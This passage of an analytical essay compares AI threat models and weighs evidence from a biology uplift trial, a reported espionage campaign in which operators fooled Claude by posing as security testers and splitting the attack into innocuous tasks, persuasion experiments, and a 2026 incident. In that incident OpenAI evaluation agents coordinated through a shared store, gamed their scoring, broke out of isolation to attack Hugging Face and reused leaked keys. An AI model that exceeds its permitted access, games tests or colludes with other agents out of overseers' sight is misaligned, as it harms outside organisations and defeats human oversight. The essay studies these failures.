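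Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. He warns that the conflict could turn violent and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. A government that expects such a revolt might automate its police sooner, which would remove one of the human checks that Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve. Resistance in only one country might also encourage a rival to race ahead, or reassure it enough to slow down, depending on what each side stands to gain.

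The risk is probably lower when opponents of AI demand rules that companies and governments can accept. They could ask that companies pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders, that people review important decisions, or that the public receive a share of the profits from automation. Each would change the incentives to replace people, and none would require defeating the industry first. But people can make such demands only if they know that something is wrong. German drivers could see the price of petrol at every station, but they could not tell whether software had raised it.

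## Misuse: harm that a person chooses

In misuse, a person intends harm and uses AI to cause it, sometimes legally. The petrol-station owners, by contrast, wanted higher profits, and perhaps none of them wished drivers any harm. If an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, that is loss of control rather than misuse.

Harm counts as intended here if a person's plan depends on it, even if they feel no malice. A fraudster, for example, may bear his victims no ill will, but his plan works only if they lose their money. A side effect that a person merely foresees does not count as intended.

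The person who intends the harm does not have to be the one who types questions to the AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

AI can give people an ability they lacked, or it can make an old method cheaper or faster. The second can also create harm that would not otherwise have occurred. Suppose each attempt at a certain fraud costs $50 in labour and brings in $30 on average, so nobody tries it. If AI cuts the cost to $5, each attempt makes a profit of $25 on average, and the fraud spreads although its method is unchanged. For this reason, Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth when it estimates "uplift", meaning how much more harm somebody can do with AI than without it.

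### The five links

An argument that AI misuse will cause a particular harm has to establish five things:

1. Somebody wants to do it.
2. That person can get hold of a capable model and make it help.
3. The help adds something they could not have got from a search engine, a book or a colleague.
4. They can complete the practical steps that remain, such as obtaining materials.
5. Defences fail to stop the attack or contain the damage.

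Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some attack. Of these, 20% can make a capable model help them, half of those learn something they need, 1% of those complete the practical steps, and defences stop nine in ten of the rest. The expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1.

A better model that taught everyone what they needed would double this to 0.2. But a test of the model's knowledge would not measure the 1%. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on the way to a biological attack.

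Multiplying the percentages works only if each one is measured among the people who got through the earlier links. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can get round a model's safeguards and 10% could do the laboratory work. If the two abilities are unrelated, 1% of would-be attackers have both, but if the same people have both, the figure is 10%. AI might also affect several links at once. Guerra asks whether a model could motivate someone to do harm as well as help with the technical work. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking one essential step makes that route less likely but leaves other routes open.

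### A trial with 153 novices

The best experiment on the third link comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

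Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we treat the internet group's 6.6% as exact, that interval corresponds to a true rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore neither showed that AI helped nor ruled it out.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

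After seeing the main result, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The AI group also got further in the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

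Even a novice who completed every task would have been far from having a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks and could ask other people for help. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them. He adds that this one tested only whether AI could help novices do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. It did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, which is harder to study.

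### What the trial leaves open for newer models

The low success rates could mean that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, or that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to investigate why. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested poor technique. However, many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used the right materials with the right method, so up to 41% of those who started correctly succeeded.

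Bad advice therefore probably explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate the ability of the rest of the group, since the 29 may have been the more able participants. But the trial now looks like weaker evidence that inexperience will keep novices from succeeding. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Only a new trial could show how much better novices do with better advice.

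Companies cannot wait for that trial before they release models, so they rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its 2026 models, it says the evidence "is no longer certain", and it has released the most capable ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a wide range of biology questions. The restrictions are a precaution, as Anthropic has not found that the models provide such help. Its assessment concerns skilled users, so it does not conflict with a weak result for novices.

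Anthropic makes a firmer claim about cyberattacks, where it can observe actual misuse. It cites attackers who used its weaker models as evidence that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards limit harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, but Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

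The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. Some worked on making viruses more dangerous, which can help people prepare for a natural outbreak but also creates knowledge that an attacker could use. Anthropic says explicitly that it is not claiming the scientists intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* nevertheless describes researchers as having used the models "to develop biological weapons", which attributes harmful intent to them without evidence.

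The cases are much better evidence about access. One group that Anthropic banned regained access within days. Safeguards also had some effect. The filters confined a researcher studying bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help those models gave to be mostly clerical.

### The espionage campaign

One reported espionage case involves all five links. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then did most of the work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.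 The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If human labour were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. In practice the gain was probably smaller, because Claude's output sometimes listed passwords as working when they were not, and people had to check its results. AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much of the harm it caused. The group was well funded and relied mainly on standard hacking tools, so it might have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, but more slowly and at greater cost.

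Many security specialists doubted the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says some called it "made up" and others thought it overstated. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. An Anthropic representative told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all of the company's reasons for attributing the campaign to China. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, The Stack reported.

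LeCun's charge would explain an exaggeration, but it does not show that Anthropic exaggerated. Anthropic was also admitting that criminals had fooled its product. The lack of logs is the more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% figure without them.

A little more of Anthropic's 2026 report can be checked. It describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products recognised it. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July 2026. Microsoft's account is better evidence that the operation existed than that AI contributed what Anthropic describes.

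### Persuasion

Persuasion is a useful comparison because researchers can directly measure how much ability AI adds and compare it with experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the first experiment, they rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions.

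AI's advantage over the human debaters came from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders had misled them.

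In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. Four and a half months later, neither group of participants was detectably more generous when offered a new chance to give. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

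This is strong evidence for the third link but for very little else. Raising money for children is not misuse, although a fraudster could use the same skill. The participants also agreed to take part and were paid, and in the first experiment they typically spent 14 minutes talking. A propagandist would have to find people willing to talk that long, probably more than once, because the effect fades quickly. It is also unclear how much personal tailoring would help, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier findings on that question as conflicting.

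### Lawful power and harmful products

An elected government might use AI to identify its critics, replace officials who might refuse orders, and run chatbots that defend its record, with parliament passing a law for each measure and the courts approving. This is misuse only if the plan requires other people to lose their power. Ministers who want to make sure that nobody can vote them out are misusing AI, even if every measure is lawful. If they instead automate offices to save money and would be just as content for citizens to keep their influence, the loss of influence is a side effect and the case is closer to gradual disempowerment.

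The ministers intend to make it impossible for their opponents to remove them, and whether that is a harm does not depend on whether they think they are protecting the country. Proving this intention is harder, because an honest government might pass the same laws and give the same reasons. An honest government might also build the system and leave it to a dishonest successor. It is therefore safer to limit what any government may do with such a system than to try to judge its motives.

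A commercial model's safeguards would offer little protection in this case, because a government can train its own model or order a company to supply one. Courts, elections and a free press are the defences that matter. Private companies could gain similar influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers of persuasive AI could favour one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

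A company might keep selling an AI companion after its own researchers find that heavy use makes some customers lonelier. If a version without this effect would earn as much, the loneliness is a side effect that the company knowingly accepts. If the company has found that lonelier customers subscribe for longer, and designs the product to keep them lonely, its profit depends on the harm and the case is misuse. In the first case, the company may still be guilty of serious wrongdoing. But if competitors would sell the same product, replacing the company's managers might achieve little, and the harm is closer to structural.

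Anthropic's report describes a real case near this boundary. A platform gave scientists covert access to Claude in regions that Anthropic does not serve. When Claude's filters interfered, the developer routed requests that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. The developer apparently wanted to satisfy customers, so this is not necessarily misuse. But the arrangement makes access easier for every customer, including any who intend harm.

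### How structure changes the chances of misuse

The platform also shows why one careful company may achieve little alone. If a customer can send a refused request elsewhere, the most permissive capable model determines what people can get. Open release makes this problem harder to fix. RAND researchers tested several models that anyone can download and found them comparable to the leading commercial ones. Removing the downloadable models' safeguards was cheap and almost trivial. Guerra also stresses the benefits of open models, which support open research and let organisations run AI without depending on a supplier. The case for releasing a particular model therefore depends on how much it would add to what attackers can already download, and on whether the later links would still stop them.

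Those later links depend on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, and each has a 0.1% chance of a weakness that an attacker finds before anyone fixes it. The attacker needs only one, so the chance of a break-in is about 63%. If defenders use AI to cut the 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a break-in falls to about 10%. If attackers instead use AI to find weaknesses ten times as fast, a break-in is practically certain. The outcome depends on which side adopts AI sooner and how quickly organisations install fixes.

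Defenders cannot fix a biological weakness by sending out an update. RAND therefore recommends defenses at every stage of an attack, including controlling access to powerful tools, screening orders for genetic material, early detection, and tracing attacks to their source. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state, though the prospect of being identified might deter one.

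Commercial pressure limits how much companies learn about their models before release. According to METR, a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four leading models came out during the biology trial. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are bad. It acknowledges that this works only if a release can be reversed, which isn't possible for models that people have already downloaded.

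A company that delays a release to run its own trial bears the cost, while its competitors learn from the result for free. Shared funding would reduce that problem. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new British AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The biology trial cost only $1.9 million, and METR says the main obstacle to running more is a shortage of skilled people.

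## Loss of control: harm from what the system itself pursues

A model being tested for its ability to help an attacker may attack something real. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of its AI agents when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to, so this was loss of control rather than misuse. How serious the loss of control was depends on how one defines the term.

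### Active, passive and lasting loss

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, review the many meanings of "loss of control" and adopt the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss. In active loss, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it does. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, as when bank staff approve an AI system's loan decisions without reading them. This can happen even if the system never resists oversight. Gradual disempowerment would be mostly a passive loss, spread over a whole society.

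Passive loss makes active loss easier. If a system takes ten suspicious actions and staff read a random 20% of its logs, the chance that they miss all ten is about 11%. If they grow complacent and read only 2%, the chance rises to about 82%.

Definitions also differ on whether the loss of control must be permanent. The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even temporarily. Read literally, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, because it would cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, including a chatbot that answers in the wrong language.

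Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compare such definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, fear that the vagueness will produce false alarms and hide real warning signs. They propose three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
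- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. But economic impact is a poor measure of persistence. A system that copied itself onto computers nobody could find, and then did nothing for years, would have almost no economic impact, even though nobody could stop it. The scale also leaves out human disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain, so it has no clear place for a future in which people live comfortably but can never again overrule AI.

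### The argument from goal-directed systems

The case for expecting active loss of control has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems pursue goals.
2. Some of these goals are not the ones people intended.
3. Many goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps its options open and gathers resources.
4. Safeguards sometimes fail to stop a system that acts accordingly.

A lasting loss needs a further premise, that people cannot recover afterwards.

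Most of the argument does not depend on whether a machine can intend harm, because it requires only goal-directed behaviour. A system would intend harm in a strong sense if it had a lasting aim, understood that people objected to what it was doing and did it anyway, but it can behave in a goal-directed way without that understanding.

Companies deliberately train agents to keep working when one approach fails, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use. Unintended goals can arise because developers reward what they can measure. In a training example from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. The reward made similar behaviour more likely in future, whether or not the agent understood why this was wrong.

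The premise about options and resources also depends on the system having some grasp of means and ends, or a habit that training has rewarded. Suppose a system could bring about any of ten outcomes, and it could be switched off in only one of them. If its goal is one of the ten, chosen at random, staying on helps in nine cases out of ten. But developers do not choose goals at random, and a system that only has to finish a report by noon gains little from still running at one o'clock. The premise is much more convincing for open-ended goals than for small tasks.

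Safeguards can fail regardless of what the system pursues, for example because a firewall is badly configured. Strong intent matters for one version of the loss-of-control argument, in which a system behaves well in tests and waits for a better opportunity. Such a system must have an aim that lasts beyond the test and must understand that people would object to that aim.

Stix and colleagues add that a pure malfunction could cause a loss of control without any misaligned goal. They think it highly unlikely that society could avoid such threats forever once AI systems have enough access to do great damage. That follows if the yearly risk stays the same. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one event in 50 years is about 40%. But if the risk starts at 1% and people cut it by a tenth every year, the chance of an event ever happening stays below 10%.

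In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how close current models are to meeting the conditions for loss of control. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a model with a zero on any of them gets zero overall. They also ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when a model completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing.

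Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. Because only 13 models were tested, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built each case around traits they had already scored, which makes a high correlation less surprising. GPT-5.2 was less prone to failure than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two were similarly capable. This result is more informative because it suggests that a model's tendency to do harm can differ from its ability. Multiplying the scores leaves out pure malfunctions and passive loss of control, since neither requires a misaligned motive.

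### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of them probably had impossible tasks, because no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 problems.

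Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, and OpenAI let them read transcripts in which the agents had written out their reasoning. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a software store they all used. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet through flaws in the store, then used exposed login details and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to access private data and code.

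Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they stated that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They acted on this. OpenAI's scoring program did not read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

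According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing joined it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, but the transcripts suggest otherwise. OpenAI instead describes the motive as an attempt to find solutions online. Some agents may have been doing that, but it does not explain why agents that could already compute their flags joined in.

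The investigators had six days on site to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably or overstated their coordination. They could not query the unreleased research model that ran the other 95%.

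### Faulty tests and human decisions

In May, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload it, and agents continued to leave each other notes there. On 27 June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the store as a message board, but the people on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of incidents had not yet understood how important the message board was. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these missed warnings as the main news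 in OpenAI's report.

Other cases also combined capable agents with faulty setups. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into real organisations, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

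*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how, starting in May, OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read web pages found a way to write on a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits, in which they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. In another OpenAI training run, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no button for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was rewarded.

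### Capability, tendency and lasting loss

These cases are strong evidence of capability. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. But the agents in July ran without the usual filters, and some had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy.

A single percentage for how often a model misbehaves would mean little without a description of the test. The unsolved problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This makes sense if agents cheat mainly when honest work cannot succeed. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were just 6% of them, but many of the others may never have found the board. OpenAI later reported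 that the tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on how long a loss of control must last to count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of loss of control for AI that companies use internally. It is based on whether people can still check, stop or undo what the AI does to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

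| Definition | What it requires | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No clear path to regaining control | Not met, since OpenAI shut the models down |
| EU code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably met until OpenAI noticed |
| Carlucci and colleagues | People cannot act in time to prevent serious harm | Met, if the break-in counts as serious harm |
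| Stix and colleagues | One of three degrees | Probably a deviation, judging by the known damage |

People regained control partly by luck. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some unexpected process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But a group's access can outlast its members. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights.

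The incident supports only part of the premise about options and resources. The agents readily collected passwords and access, but some also volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs. Neither account shows them trying to survive beyond the test or to keep power for its own sake. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. It is a good warning about agents that ignore limits to finish a task, but much weaker evidence about whether people could lose control permanently. Carlucci and colleagues count no catastrophic loss of control so far.

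### Whose goal was it?

The incident is a hard case for the two tests of whose aim explains a harm. It passes the goodwill test, since nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. The goal test is harder to apply because OpenAI had told the agents to obtain the flags, and there is nothing harmful about trying to pass an exam. One could therefore see the attack as over-eager pursuit of an assigned goal, not the result of a harmful machine goal.

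But OpenAI's instructions ruled out every method except the intended weakness. Agents that pursued only what OpenAI intended would have reported that the task was impossible and stopped. These agents tried to pass by any means, a goal nobody had intended, so it was their own in the sense used here. The break-in was part of their plan rather than a side effect, because the plan depended on entering systems that were closed to them, much as a fraudster's plan depends on his victims' loss. By the standard that applies to people, they intended the break-in, and the incident fails the goal test.

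The agents even met part of the strong definition of intent, because they recognised that the attack was out of bounds and went ahead. But they seem to have lacked a lasting aim, since tricking the scorer was worthwhile only while there was a test to pass.

It is less clear whether the attack was also structural. If any one of the 700 agents had refused, the attack would still have continued, which is typical of a structural harm. But nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, so replacing that model might have prevented the attack. The answer depends on whether agents or models count as the actors. Some agents may also have treated other agents' messages as instructions, because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate.

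### A crowd organised around a false claim

Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and has long studied how people communicate in disasters, compares the agents with a human crowd. When an earthquake or a siege cuts off the usual means of communication, people gather on whatever channel still works, form groups, invent rules and make some sacrifices to help strangers. The agents had no permitted way to contact each other, and they behaved similarly. They set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes, and one agent ended up directing hundreds of others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest.

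This crowd of agents organised itself around the false claim that the scorer would read transcripts. The agents took the claim from a document and confirmed it to each other, which increased their agreement without adding evidence. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures, which could verify who had sent a message but not whether it was true. Simon therefore separates three questions: whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its permitted bounds. The agents often coordinated well, but they were wrong about the scorer and went far beyond their permitted bounds.

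The false claim probably mattered a great deal. Had the agents known that the scorer checked only the flag, they would have had little reason to investigate the scorer. They would still have cheated, but they might well have left Hugging Face alone. The belief was not self-fulfilling, because it did not change the scorer. Nor was it clearly a case of collective unwisdom, because the group lacked the information it needed rather than simply failing to use it. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not tell the others whether its flag had passed. The agents partly got round this with automatic messages triggered by the scorer, but these never revealed whether the scorer read transcripts.

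Simon worked from published accounts and chose behaviours that resembled those of human crowds, so he cannot say how typical they were. Some agents refused to join, but only a handful considered alerting a person and none did. Crowds of agents also do not always work together well. On Silo-Bench, a set of test problems Simon cites, agents exchanged many messages but never solved the hardest tasks in groups of 50 or more. The near-unanimity in July may have arisen because agents followed the majority, as in the conformity experiments, or because copies of one model reached the same conclusion separately.

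### Reward, crowd or company?

OpenAI first points to reward-seeking: during the training runs that led to the incident, it found that agents cheated more and more often probed their surroundings for unintended ways to succeed. A model with that history could be expected to look for a way around an impossible task. Reward-seeking explains the agents' sacrifices less well. Many of the agents that volunteered thought they were giving up little, because they had seen a flag too early and believed this had already ruined their chances. But others set up devices that might spoil their own score and whose results they would never see. OpenAI's training in teamwork may have carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

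Another explanation is that the company's oversight was weak. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Carlucci and colleagues suggest how such gaps arise, using public documents to analyse a typical AI company with methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The documents gave someone authority to widen a model's use before an audit but named no one with authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a valid safeguard fails if people apply it too late. Both points fit the decision of 27 June, although they were not studying OpenAI's incident. Weak oversight explains why nobody stopped the agents, but it doesn't explain why they attacked. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment failed as much as security did.

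All three explanations can be true, because they concern different things: why the agents cheated, why they cheated together and why nobody stopped them. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time to find out how much each contributed.

Investigators could test whether rewards caused the cheating by retraining the model without the episodes in which it was rewarded for cheating, then giving it the same impossible tasks. If the retrained model reported that it was stuck, those rewards were probably decisive. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data and run such experiments.

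Researchers could test the crowd explanation by keeping the model the same and changing what the agents could tell each other. If agents working alone attacked outside systems just as often, the crowd would have added little to their motive, though it might still have added to their ability. Researchers could also post a credible correction to the false claim about the scorer. If the agents then stopped targeting Hugging Face, that claim had been motivating the attack.

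The company's role is harder to isolate. A rule that stopped every test after an alarm would almost certainly have prevented this attack, but that would not explain why the agents attempted it. A more informative study would compare companies that have similar models but different procedures, and count both attempted and successful break-ins. If procedures matter most, the companies should see similar numbers of attempts but different numbers of successful break-ins.

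Outsiders cannot run most of these tests because OpenAI has shut down the research model and keeps the full transcripts private. But they can study the wiki edits, which are public. Simon proposes counting how often agents corrected a false claim and how often they passed it on.

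## What evidence supports each threat model

The Hugging Face attack left transcripts, dates and a known victim. Other threat models have no such event and rest more on theory, experiments or expert opinion. The table compares what each kind of evidence can establish. Its category of self-fulfilling expectations includes stories that shape AI systems.

| Threat model | Theory | Controlled experiment | Field observation | Incident record | Expert judgement |
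|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling expectations | When a belief can decide an outcome, as in a stag hunt | That a supposed prediction changes some people's choices, and that training text changes some models' answers | That panics can hit sound banks, but not that beliefs drive an AI race | That leaders cite rivals when they speed up, but not what they would otherwise have done | Whether specialists find the mechanism plausible |
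| Collective unwisdom | How copying and shared errors waste a group's information | That language models share mistakes and groups of agents can get stuck | Whether people who rely on one model make the same mistakes at work, which few have measured | That trading programs can amplify a shock, as in 2010 | Which interactions most need testing |
| Structural risk | That choices which suit each actor can harm them all | That simulated pricing programs can keep prices high | That petrol margins rose where both local rivals had apparently adopted pricing software | Little, because gradual harm seldom has a date | How severe specialists expect races and concentrated power to be |
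| Misuse | Which steps an attack needs | How much a model adds at one step, such as persuasion | How criminals and spies use models, where companies detect them | That AI helped in a break-in, but not how the attackers would have done without it | Which attacks specialists fear most |
| Loss of control | Why open-ended goals can favour gathering resources | Whether a model breaks rules in a particular test | How often agents break rules in ordinary use | That agents attacked a company without instructions to, but not that people could lose control for good | How likely specialists think an outcome that nobody has seen |

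### Testing one model and testing a society

A developer can test part of the case for misuse or loss of control on a single model. The developer can switch off the filters, give the model a dangerous task, record the result, then repeat the test with one condition changed. Such tests leave out how patient attackers are, how quickly defenders respond and what many copies of the model might do together. But they allow a fair comparison, either with the same model under other conditions or with people who work without it.

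Structural harm appears only when many actors respond to each other, and their responses usually distort comparisons between those who adopt AI and those who don't. Suppose two groups of firms each have 100 jobs in total, and only one group adopts AI. The adopters cut two jobs and win customers from the other firms, which then cut ten. A researcher who compares the groups finds 98 jobs in one and 90 in the other, and might conclude that AI protects jobs, although total employment has fallen from 200 to 188. The comparison is misleading because AI also affected the firms that didn't adopt it, through competition.

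German petrol stations were unusually well suited to research because some had no local competitor and could serve as a comparison. No such comparison exists for the world economy or the contest between the United States and China, so researchers have to rely on simulations, earlier technologies and places that adopt AI at different times. The shortage of experiments on structural catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small, and no evidence that it is large.

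### From limited harm to catastrophe

AI has not yet caused a society-wide catastrophe, so every threat model requires extrapolating from smaller-scale evidence. For misuse, this means extrapolating from stolen data to mass deaths, and for loss of control, from an intrusion that lasted days to one that nobody can ever end. For structural risk, it means extrapolating from higher petrol prices to people who can no longer influence their governments. Collective expectations may require the most extrapolation, from study participants who gave up a dollar to states that race because they expect a race.

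Counting small harms helps only a little in estimating how often large ones will happen. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million. If incidents become a tenth as common with each tenfold increase in cost, one that costs $100 billion or more will happen about once a century. If they become a fifth as common, one will happen about every three years. A good record would show which pattern holds among small incidents, but not whether it continues at a scale nobody has seen. Large disasters may also work differently from small ones. For example, a virus can spread from person to person, unlike a poison.

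### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm, mostly from the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies these reports by criteria such as whether a person or an AI system caused the harm and whether the outcome was intentional.

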